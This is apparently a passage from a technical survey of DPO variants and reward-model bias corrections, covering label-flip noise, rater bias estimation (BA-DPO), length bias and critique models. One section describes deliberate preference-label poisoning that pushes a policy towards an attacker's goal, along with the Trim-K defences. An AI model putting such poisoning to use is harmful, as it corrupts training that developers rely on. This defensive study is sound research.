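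### Two corrections for a known flip rate

A developer can correct for the overall flip rate ε even when nothing distinguishes one rater from another. Let m be the margin, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which is positive when the policy's ranking agrees with the recorded preference. The ordinary loss is ℓ(m) = −ln σ(m), and it becomes ℓ(−m) if the recorded preference is reversed.

Conservative DPO, which the researcher Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

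$$\ell_{\text{cons}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

The mixture limits how confident the policy becomes in any one record. With ε = 0.2, the loss on a single record is lowest when σ(m) is 0.8, and training lowers the margin if σ(m) rises above that. However, the average loss over correct and flipped records doesn't equal the loss on clean data.

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for a loss that does have this property. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every record has the same chance ε of being flipped. The new loss should then satisfy two equations, one for each direction of the pair:

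$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(-m) = \ell(m), \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(-m) + \varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{rob}}(m) = \ell(-m)$$

Solving them gives robust DPO:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

It subtracts the expected effect of flips and then rescales. Take ε = 0.2 and a pair for which the policy favours the better answer with a margin of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.313 for a correct record and 1.313 for a flipped one. The robust losses are

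$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.313 - 0.2 \times 1.313}{0.6} = -0.02, \qquad \frac{0.8 \times 1.313 - 0.2 \times 0.313}{0.6} = 1.65$$

Four records in five are correct, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.313, exactly the clean loss.

The weight that each loss gives to a record shows how this affects training. Conservative DPO subtracts ε from the ordinary DPO weight, and robust DPO adds ε/(1−2ε). At the same margin of 1, the weights are:

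| Loss | Weight of a correct record | Weight of a flipped record | Average push towards the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, no flips | 0.27 | – | 0.27 |
| Ordinary DPO, 20% flips | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Conservative DPO, 20% flips | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO, 20% flips | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.27 |

Robust DPO gives a record with a flipped label more weight than ordinary DPO does and relies on the correct records to outweigh it, so it doesn't protect the policy from an individual mistake.

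With enough data, random label flips don't change which answer scores higher under ordinary DPO as long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, but they do weaken the preference. If raters truly prefer answer A 90% of the time, flipping 20% of the labels reduces A's recorded share to 74% and the score gap between the two answers from 2.20 to 1.05. Conservative DPO reduces the gap further, to 0.59, and robust DPO restores it to 2.20. When preferences are slight, flips multiply every gap by roughly 1 − 2ε, so training at β = 0.06 on data with 20% flips gives about the same policy as training at β = 0.1 on clean data. A developer who tunes β may therefore get much of the benefit of robust DPO without using it.

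### The cost in variance and the effect of a wrong flip rate

Robust DPO removes the average error but makes individual losses more variable. In the example, the standard deviation that flips cause in the loss rises from 0.40 under ordinary DPO to 0.67. Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simplified policy whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, that training needs roughly 1/(1−2ε)² times as much data as it would with no flips. This is 1.6 times as much data at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

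The developer also has to supply ε. If a share s of the records favours A, robust DPO with an assumed flip rate e treats the true preference for A as (s − e)/(1 − 2e). When the recorded share is 74% and the true flip rate is 20%, the results are:

| Assumed flip rate | Preference for A that training aims at | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
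| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | More than 100% | Grows without limit |

Overestimating the flip rate is riskier than underestimating it. An estimate that is too low only partly corrects for the flips. But if the estimate exceeds the share of records that favour the losing answer, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. Overestimation is likely when the flip rate is estimated from how often raters agree, because raters also disagree on toss-ups, and this inflates the estimate.

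A pair with only one record has no votes for the losing answer, so any assumed flip rate above zero has the same effect on it. In practice, learning from many related pairs at once and stopping training after a limited number of steps both restrain the growth.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier's scores as the ground truth and reversed 40% of the comparisons at random. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO trained on unaltered labels also scored 0.99. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised the score after PPO from 0.78 to 0.94. These conditions suit the method because the researchers had removed close pairs and every remaining comparison was equally likely to be reversed.

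Robust DPO has had mixed results on data without added flips. On Anthropic's comparisons, for which the researchers chose ε = 0.1 by trial, it improved the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 51% relative to its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. In tests by Cao and colleagues, robust DPO matched ordinary DPO on the Mistral model but did worse on the Llama model, with a length-adjusted win rate of 37.3% compared with 40.8%.

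### Soft labels

Conservative DPO is a simple form of soft labelling. A soft label replaces the single recorded winner with a probability q that the first answer is better. If p is the policy's probability for that answer, the loss is

$$-\,q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

and it is lowest at p = q. Conservative DPO uses q = 1 − ε for every recorded winner. That treats a unanimous verdict and a near-tie alike, and makes little use of what the developer may know about a pair. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, softening all labels equally changed DPO's length-adjusted win rate by only about one point.

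When several people judge the same pair, their votes give a more informative label. If three out of four prefer A, q is 0.75 and the score gap settles at ln 3, or 1.1. Training on the majority's choice alone would push the gap upwards indefinitely. Soft labels also keep the minority's preference in the data. But four votes give only a rough estimate of the chance that a rater chooses A. If that chance is 75% for each rater, all four will choose A about a third of the time, so a developer might shrink extreme shares towards 50%.

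When a pair has only one vote, a reward model can supply a soft label for it. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's score differences instead of the recorded choices, a technique called distillation. It reports that this performed about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data, particularly with an extra KL penalty that makes training more cautious. Because the score differences are finite, the policy doesn't push margins up without limit, but the scores can still reflect biases that the raters share.

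### Error rates that depend on the item

A person is more likely to misjudge two long technical answers than two short greetings. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, published in December 2025, therefore estimate a separate flip probability for each pair:

$$\varepsilon_x = \sigma(\omega \cdot h(x) + \omega_0)$$

Here h(x) is a list of features of the pair and ω holds their learned weights. The features are the two answers' average length and the size of the difference in length, along with similar figures for how predictable the policy finds the text and how highly it scores each answer. Their method, FA-DPO, minimises

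$$-\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big]$$

where p is the policy's probability for the recorded choice. Training alternates between updating the flip model and updating the policy.

This loss reduces the influence of records that the policy strongly contradicts. When the policy favours the other answer by 2, ordinary DPO gives the record a weight of 0.88, and FA-DPO with ε = 0.2 gives it 0.23. If the estimated flip probability is above 50%, training moves the policy towards the answer that the record marks as worse.

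The data alone can't always distinguish a weak preference from a strong one with many flipped labels. If 74% of recorded ratings favour one answer, the true preference could be 90% with 20% of labels flipped, 80% with 10% flipped, or 74% with none. FA-DPO chooses between these explanations by assuming that flips depend on the features it uses. Those features are designed to stay the same when the two answers swap places, so FA-DPO can represent raters who make more mistakes when the lengths differ greatly, but not raters who favour the longer answer. Such raters make mistakes when the shorter answer is better, and the size of the length difference doesn't show which answer is shorter.

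In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, FA-DPO withstood simulated flips far better than the alternatives. With 40% of the UltraFeedback comparisons reversed, it ranked 70.8% of unaltered test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO, 53.9% for conservative DPO and 47.7% for robust DPO. Robust DPO's correction is exact only when every pair has the same flip rate, and it did worse than ordinary DPO, which makes no correction.

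The simulation favoured FA-DPO, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of logistic model that FA-DPO fits. They made the task somewhat harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. FA-DPO helped less with writing answers than with ranking them. When 40% of the labels were flipped, its answers won 69.8% of comparisons with the starting model's answers, against 67.1% for conservative DPO and 64.4% for ordinary DPO. Without added flips, FA-DPO won 66.9% and ordinary DPO 67.0%.

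### Deliberately reversed labels

Random flips mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose which labels to reverse. Suppose an attacker reverses every comparison that mentions a certain product, and these make up 2% of the data. The overall flip rate is then only 2%, but all the labels about that product are wrong. Robust DPO with ε = 0.02 would push the policy slightly harder in the attacker's direction than ordinary DPO would.

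Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, published in October 2026, designed a defence that doesn't need to identify the reversed labels. They analyse a simplified policy whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features ψ. For such a policy, reversing a label always changes that pair's contribution to the gradient (the direction in which training moves the model) by the same amount, whatever the policy has learned so far. The size of the change is

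$$s = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l) \rVert$$

A developer can calculate s for every pair before training, and s doesn't depend on which answer was recorded as the winner. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest s. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but reduces their weight, giving the least weight to the pairs that could do the most damage.

If the attacker reverses at most K of the N labels, the reversed labels that Trim-K misses change the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the largest s among the remaining pairs. Removing correct comparisons adds error, which Yang and colleagues also bound. The guarantee fails if K is smaller than the number of reversed labels, and the developer loses good data if K is much too large.

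The researchers tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons from a dataset of forum preferences, with 30% of the labels reversed. They measured how far each policy's choices among candidate answers diverged from those of a policy trained on the original labels. When the attack reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest s, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and Soft-Trim-K reduced it to 0.064. This is the easiest case for Trim-K because it removes exactly the pairs the attacker changed.

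A more realistic attacker selects labels that move the policy towards a particular goal. Against such an attack, a penalty for moving away from the starting model gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced this by only 9%, to 0.118. In tests with fewer reversed labels, the information lost by trimming and the effect of the penalty could outweigh the harm from the attack. The main experiments used simple models trained on precomputed text features, and Yang and colleagues offer no guarantee for full language models. Limiting how many labels any one account can contribute may be a more practical first defence.

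### Comparing the methods at the same flip rates

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) compared six training methods at several flip rates. Its own method, also called CompassDPO, needs no estimate of ε. After the first 30% of training, it partly reverses the loss on a limited number of pairs that the policy strongly contradicts. It also reduces the influence of the highest-loss pairs in each batch, without removing them, so that a few of them don't dominate an update. In a separate test of the two parts, reducing the influence of high-loss pairs helped more than the partial reversal.

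The other methods included IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and Dr.DPO, which guards against outliers in the data. The researchers trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on about 27,000 safety comparisons and reversed some of them at random. GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers, with these win rates:

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
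|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% |

CompassDPO did best throughout, but its lead over ordinary DPO was 15.7 points with no added flips and narrowed to 13.3 points with 30% added flips. Most of its advantage therefore has little to do with resisting them. The original labels may have contained many errors that it handled better, or it may have trained the model more effectively. Ordinary DPO lost little from the added flips because, even in its best case on unaltered data, its win rate was only four points above the untrained model's 40.2%.

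The share of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe shows a similar pattern. As flips increased from 0% to 30%, the share rose from 57% to 69% with ordinary DPO and from 13% to 22% with CompassDPO. IPO had the smallest rise, from 62% to 69%, followed by robust DPO, from 58% to 66%, but both started much higher than CompassDPO.

The older methods ranked differently on larger models. With Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters and no added flips, robust DPO won 82% of comparisons, ordinary DPO 69% and conservative DPO 59%. The weight each loss gives to a record follows the same order, so part of the difference may come from how strongly each method trained the model in the time available. A fair comparison would tune β and the length of training separately for each loss. The earlier comparison of Skywork reward models also suggested that modified losses may add less than better data.

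### Whether artificial flips resemble human errors

The flip rates in these experiments look realistic compared with published estimates. *ROPO* (2024) cites several studies that found 20–40% noise in preference data from both human raters and language models. But that figure includes ambiguous preferences, where neither choice is a mistake, as well as incorrect ones.

Artificial flips also differ from human errors in which comparisons they affect. Random flipping is as likely to reverse a clear comparison, such as one between a helpful answer and an abusive one, as a close one. People often get close comparisons wrong but seldom clear ones. Reversing clear comparisons probably exaggerates the damage from carelessness. It also makes the errors easy for a method to detect, because the policy soon assigns the recorded preferences a low probability.

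Random flips make errors that raters share look easier to correct than they are. For example, two datasets could each have 20% of their labels wrong. In the first, every pair has a 20% chance of being recorded the wrong way round, and robust DPO can recover the true preferences with enough data. In the second, raters are always right about 80% of the pairs and always wrong about the rest, where the worse answer is more convincing. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 then pushes the policy towards the convincing wrong answers even harder than ordinary DPO does. CompassDPO and RE-PO would reverse these wrong labels only if the policy had already learned from other pairs that they were wrong.

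A better test would start with comparisons that both crowd workers and experts have judged. Researchers could train one policy on the crowd's labels, one on the experts' labels, and one on the crowd's labels with the correction under test, then have experts judge all three policies' answers. They could measure how well the correction handles real mistakes by the share of the gap between the first two policies that it closes. They could also randomly flip the experts' labels at the crowd's measured error rate to see how far artificial errors differ from human ones.

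## Removing a bias that raters share

Weighting raters by accuracy and correcting for randomly flipped votes don't remove a bias that raters share. To correct it, a developer has to identify the feature that raters favor and decide, with only partial help from the votes, how much of that preference is a mistake.

### What votes leave open

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, each judge many pairs made up of a long answer and a short one. Ana picks the long answer 73% of the time and Ben 50%, so their log-odds in favour of length are 1 and 0. All of these explanations fit their votes equally well:

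| What long answers are really worth | Ana's bias towards length | Ben's bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | +1 | 0 |
| Half a point more | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| One point more | 0 | −1 |

More votes would only confirm the 73% and the 50%. In every row, though, Ana favours length by one point more than Ben does.

The proof by Ferrara and colleagues covers any number of raters and any scores. They give each rater k a bias θ_k towards answers with a chosen feature, and let δ(y) be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Rater k then prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

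$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \theta_k\,\big[\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

If we add c to the score of every answer that has the feature and subtract c from every rater's bias, the probability of every vote stays the same, because the first change adds c[δ(y₁) − δ(y₂)] inside σ and the second subtracts it. Votes alone therefore cannot determine c, however many there are.

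Differences between raters' biases don't have this problem. When raters j and k judge the same pair of answers, and only one answer has the feature, subtracting one rater's log-odds from the other's cancels the quality of the answers and leaves θ_j − θ_k. Two raters with no such pair in common can still be compared through a chain of other raters, each of whom shares such a pair with the next. If the raters fall into groups that have no such pairs in common with each other, each group has its own unknown c.

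Training magnifies differences in score, so the choice of c matters a great deal. At β = 0.1, the first and last rows of the table lead to policies whose odds of a long answer differ by a factor of about 22,000.

### Supplying the missing number

The simplest choice is to treat the raters' entire shared preference for a feature as bias. The policy then uses the feature as often as the reference model does. This works for a feature such as a name at the end of an answer, provided that the reference model isn't itself biased for or against it. It works less well for length, since some longer answers really are better.

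A developer can instead set a target rate. If the model uses the feature with probability p and the target is t, the score of answers with the feature has to change by

$$c = \beta\left[\ln\frac{t}{1-t} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

For example, one of the models that Ferrara and colleagues trained with DPO signed its answers with a woman's name 96.7% of the time. At β = 0.1, lowering that rate to 50% takes a change of −0.34. It is hard to justify a target for length or formatting because neither has an obvious fair rate.

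The remaining option is outside evidence. Ferrara and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased, though they haven't tried it. If these people chose the long answer 57% of the time on the pairs where Ana chose it 73% of the time, length would be worth about 0.3 and Ana's bias would be about 0.7. But it is hard to know who is unbiased. Experts may also like long answers too much, in which case their judgments would give the wrong level.

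### How BA-DPO works

Bias-Adjusted DPO, or BA-DPO, puts the rater's bias into the DPO loss. Let u be the usual margin inside σ, and let b be the part of the vote that the rater's bias explains:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u + b_k)\big], \qquad b_k = \theta_k\,\big[\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big]$$

The term Z(x) still cancels, because the bias is simply added to the score. Training adjusts the policy and the biases together, and afterwards the developer keeps only the policy. In the gradient, each comparison has weight σ(−u − b) where ordinary DPO has σ(−u). At a margin of 0.5, the weights are:

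| Comparison | b | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers have the feature, or neither does | 0 | 0.38 |
| The winner has the feature the rater favours | +1 | 0.18 |
| The loser has the feature the rater favours | −1 | 0.62 |

When a rater who likes long answers picks one, the policy learns little from the choice. If the same rater picks the short answer, it must have been good enough to overcome the bias, so the comparison counts for more. The estimated bias rises when long answers win more often than the model predicts, and falls when they win less often.

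Since every value of c fits the votes equally well, the loss doesn't determine whether a shared lean ends up in θ or in the policy. In practice, whichever learns faster absorbs more of it. Ferrara and colleagues start θ at zero and give it a much higher learning rate than the policy, so θ absorbs most of the lean first. When they made one version of the policy learn four times as fast, the share of the bias removed fell from 93% to 72% for one feature and from 84% to 55% for another.

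The number of bias parameters matters for the same reason. With an independent bias for each of 227 raters, each bias received few updates, and the method removed only 17% of the lengthening that DPO caused. In the same set of runs, it removed 51% with a single bias for all raters, and within a few points of that with an average bias plus an individual deviation for each rater.

### Results with planted and real biases

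To test the method on a bias of known size, Ferrara and colleagues took 7,177 pairs of answers and added signatures to most of them. The first names came from published lists used in research on discrimination, and suggested both a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then voted, with an average bias of about one point towards women's names and another towards names associated with Black people. A third of the raters leaned the other way on race. The table shows how likely the models were to sign with each kind of name, using the version of BA-DPO with one bias for everyone:

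| Model and type of name | Before preference training | DPO | BA-DPO | Share of DPO's shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, women's names | 50% | 96% | 55% | 89% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, Black-associated names | 52% | 99% | 61% | 81% |
| 8 billion parameters, women's names | 47% | 97% | 49% | 95% |
| 8 billion parameters, Black-associated names | 52% | 99% | 56% | 93% |

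With signatures removed, the answers scored about as highly on a reward model as those from ordinary DPO. Group-DRO, a method that gives more weight to whichever group of raters the model fits worst, removed only 4–18% of the shift. It addresses disagreement between groups, and all the groups shared most of this bias.

Estimating individual biases made almost no difference to the policy, which has no information about who voted. The estimates did show which raters were biased, and their correlation with the planted biases was at least 0.95. A company could use such estimates to find raters who need clearer instructions.

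These results come from a favourable case, because the simulated raters voted according to the same formula that BA-DPO fits. The percentages also come from the model's probabilities for all 89 names. When the smaller model wrote signed answers instead, 91% of the signatures after BA-DPO had a Black-associated name, compared with 79% before preference training and essentially 100% after DPO. By that measure, BA-DPO removed only about two fifths of the shift towards Black-associated names, and about two thirds of the shift towards women's names. Ferrara and colleagues prefer the probabilities because the usual sampling settings discard unlikely first tokens, which favours names that share a common beginning, such as "La". But users see sampled answers, so a developer should check those too.

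The experiment with real raters used MultiPref, the dataset with four votes per pair. A pair counted as differing in length if one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer answer won 73% of the votes on these pairs. The table includes two earlier length corrections, R-DPO and SamPO. The "gap" is how much better the policy predicts raters' votes on pairs that differ in length than on pairs that don't, in percentage points. A large gap means that the policy has learned the raters' preference for longer answers.

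| Method | Tokens per answer, 0.5B model | Gap | Tokens per answer, 8B model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, average bias plus individual deviations | 335 | 0.1 | 347 | 4.6 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening. Whether that is the right amount depends on how many of the longer answers deserved to win, which nobody knows. The small gap doesn't settle this, because if length were partly a sign of quality, a good policy would also predict votes somewhat better on pairs that differ in length. The effect on quality is also unclear. For the 8B model, the reward model used as a judge scored BA-DPO's answers lower than DPO's (6.1 against 6.5), but it ranked all the methods in order of answer length.

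A bias that raters share doesn't always carry over to the trained model. MultiPref's raters favoured answers with markdown formatting about as strongly as they favoured long answers, yet DPO barely changed how often the models used markdown. When a bias has been found only in the votes, it is worth measuring the trained model's answers before correcting for it.

### Earlier corrections for length

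Length was the first shared bias that researchers studied in detail, probably because it is easy to measure. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted a reward model's scores for 4,000 answers against their length and found a strong correlation. To correct for this, it trained a small extra model alongside the reward model to capture the effect of length, then discarded the small model before training the policy. ODIN (2024) used a similar method, but with a single reward model that had two outputs, one for length and one for other aspects of quality.

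R-DPO, also from 2024, adds α times the difference in length between the winner and the loser inside σ. It has the same form as BA-DPO but replaces δ with length in tokens and the learned bias with a fixed α. At α = 0.005, an extra 200 tokens count as a bias of one point. At the published value of 0.02, they count as four points, which would match raters who chose the longer of two equally good answers 98% of the time. The developer sets α in advance, so training doesn't reduce it when the raters' actual bias is weaker.

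Other methods correct a finished reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it, which raised results on the RewardBench benchmark by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) says that earlier methods either assumed a straight-line relation between length and score or didn't describe its shape. It trains a small model to fit the curve. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracks length and removes it. In an older reward model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. The other reward models it tested had already been trained to avoid the bias, so there was less of it to remove.

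A near-zero correlation between length and score across all prompts can hide a length bias among answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested the post-hoc calibration on five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. Across all prompts together, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But the models only choose between answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For one Skywork reward model, the correlation went from +0.07 to −0.14 on general questions, so that it favoured shorter answers, and from about zero to +0.13 on maths problems, so that it favoured longer ones.

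The two figures can differ because some prompts call for long answers and also tend to get high scores. Length then correlates with score across prompts, even if the reward model has no preference between a long and a short answer to the same question. In that case, subtracting the correlation introduces a length bias. The effect on the chosen answers was small and varied. Quality on general questions fell for two reward models, rose for two and hardly changed for the fifth. Removing the internal direction worked better, with improvements for four of the five, although Fein had also helped to develop that method.

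### Training on counterfactual pairs

A developer can also directly train a reward model not to give extra points for a feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It began with 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train several open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

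To test how this had affected the reward models, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature. They then had it rewrite the result without the feature, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten and any side effects of rewriting would mostly cancel. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disfavored the exaggerated features, with a correlation of −0.12 between a feature's presence and their choices, while the reward model favored them, with a correlation of +0.36.

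To correct the bias, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, keeping the original winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary comparisons. The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell by 10.6 percentage points, to about 10. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

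The averages hide large differences between features. These are the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Feature | Change in how often the model chose the exaggerated answer | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
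| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Nearly all of the improvement in agreement came from vagueness and jargon. The changes for the other three features could be due to chance. The researchers also trained the reward model on the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together, and its choices moved closer to people's on all three. It chose the longer answer 45% of the time, down from 60% before the correction but still above the 34% for people.

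They didn't train a policy with the corrected reward models. Kim, Oh and Lee did in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, where they corrected the reward model using pairs designed to separate content from verbosity. According to Lamparth and colleagues' review, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 19% to 37%, and its answers became shorter. That result comes from one small model. The test of the reward model used only pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so it could not have detected whether the correction made the reward model penalize length too much.

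With either set of pairs, the decision that the feature deserves no credit comes from the developer, who writes it into the data.

### Correcting one feature can strengthen another

Features that raters like tend to occur together, so penalising one of them can push the policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They trained four models at each strength and measured how they answered factual questions:

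| Penalty λ | Tokens per answer | Correct on open questions | Average stated confidence | Correct on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% | 62% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. A test with only multiple-choice questions would not have shown this. The same training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused these changes.

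Lamparth and colleagues say this happened because a length penalty discourages caveats and reward models already score confident answers higher. In earlier research they cite, adding a higher confidence figure to an otherwise identical answer raised its score. Their explanation probably accounts for some of the change, but they didn't test it directly. The four-point rise in confidence is also small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy. The size of that fall is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the final accuracy is 29% to 52%. The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

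BA-DPO has the same weakness if the developer leaves out a feature. When Ferrara and colleagues corrected only for women's names, the smaller model still signed with Black-associated names 98.6% of the time. The correction for gender also removed only 28% of the shift, down from 89%. The model had come to use the names of Black women, so the uncorrected bias towards Black-associated names also pushed it towards women's names. R-DPO's length penalty likewise increased a feature it didn't correct for. On MultiPref, the penalty at its published strength raised the use of markdown to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

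Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the length-penalty experiment, although it might have been expected to increase because sycophantic answers can be shorter. In almost 14,400 answers from eight models to people who were in the wrong in a personal dispute, those that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A correlation between two features therefore doesn't always mean that penalising one will change the other.

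A developer can't detect these shifts by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved this by combining one reward model, one correction and one test set with four different reference models. With the first, the correction worked as intended. With the second, it improved quality but increased another bias. With the third, it lowered quality and increased another bias, and with the fourth, it lowered quality by removing too much. The test scores were identical in all four cases because they don't depend on the reference model. To detect a shift, the developer has to measure several features in the trained policy's own answers. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough of these measurements to rule out a shift to another feature, and five had lowered quality in at least one setting.

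### Removing too much

Small errors in the size of a correction have large effects on the policy. Suppose raters' liking for long answers is worth 0.3 points, of which 0.1 is deserved because long answers are slightly better. The correction should then be 0.2. At β = 0.1, a model that started with an even mix of long and short answers ends up as follows:

| Correction | Long answers after training |
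|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.2 (correct) | 73% |
| 0.3 (the whole preference) | 50% |
| 0.4 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 12% |

Treating all of the raters' preference for longer answers as bias gives up a real improvement, and correcting slightly more than that produces a model that avoids long answers even where they are better. On MultiPref, R-DPO at its published strength overcorrected by much more. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half their length before preference training, and the policy ranked the two answers in the opposite order from the raters on 71% of the pairs that differed in length.

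Overcorrecting for length does the most damage on prompts that need a long answer. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) examined two existing methods: balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the data, and separating length from quality as ODIN does. Both reduced the correlation between length and score, but they also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. The policy trained with balanced data wrote answers of 125 tokens, down from 198 before preference training. In comparisons with the uncorrected policy, an AI judge preferred the balanced-data policy 25% of the time and the uncorrected policy 45% of the time.

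Agreeing with users can also be good, because users are often right. Before the correction in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the reward models chose the more agreeable answer less often than people did. The correction lowered that rate further, and disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. For list structure, where the models had matched people almost exactly, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The sample was too small to be sure of either increase, but the design of the new pairs makes overcorrection likely. The answer with the feature loses in every new pair, so a reward model fits these pairs better the more heavily it penalises the feature. Only the amount of training and the comparisons mixed in limit the penalty. Adding pairs in which a longer or more agreeable answer deserves to win would help keep the penalty from growing too large.

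If a correction lowers quality, Lamparth and colleagues recommend training policies with weaker versions of it and comparing the results. The full correction was too strong if a partial one does better than none. If every strength makes the policy worse, the feature carried information about quality.

Bu and colleagues let the value of length depend on the prompt. Their reward model has one output for length and one for everything else, and it learns from the raters' comparisons how much the length output should count for each prompt. It can then reward length when the prompt asks for a detailed guide but not when it asks for a date. The AI judge preferred the resulting policy in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 28%. The resulting policy's answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens against 261. These results come from a single training run. Because the reward model learns from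 the same raters, it will also learn their bias if they overvalue length on a particular kind of prompt.

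## Critique models that point out errors to raters

Raters can miss errors, such as a wrong dose in a confidently worded paragraph, and correcting for length or another feature does not help with these. A critique model is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and writes comments on any errors in the answer. The rater checks the comments and then rates the answer.

### From an answer to a comment to a decision

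*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function finds the requested file's full path and refuses to open the file unless the path starts with "/safedir". The critique model quotes that line and comments that an attacker could get around the check with a link or a similarly named folder. A rater needs some knowledge of security to find this flaw, but can quickly confirm the comment because "/safedir-old/passwords.txt" is outside the folder and still passes the check.

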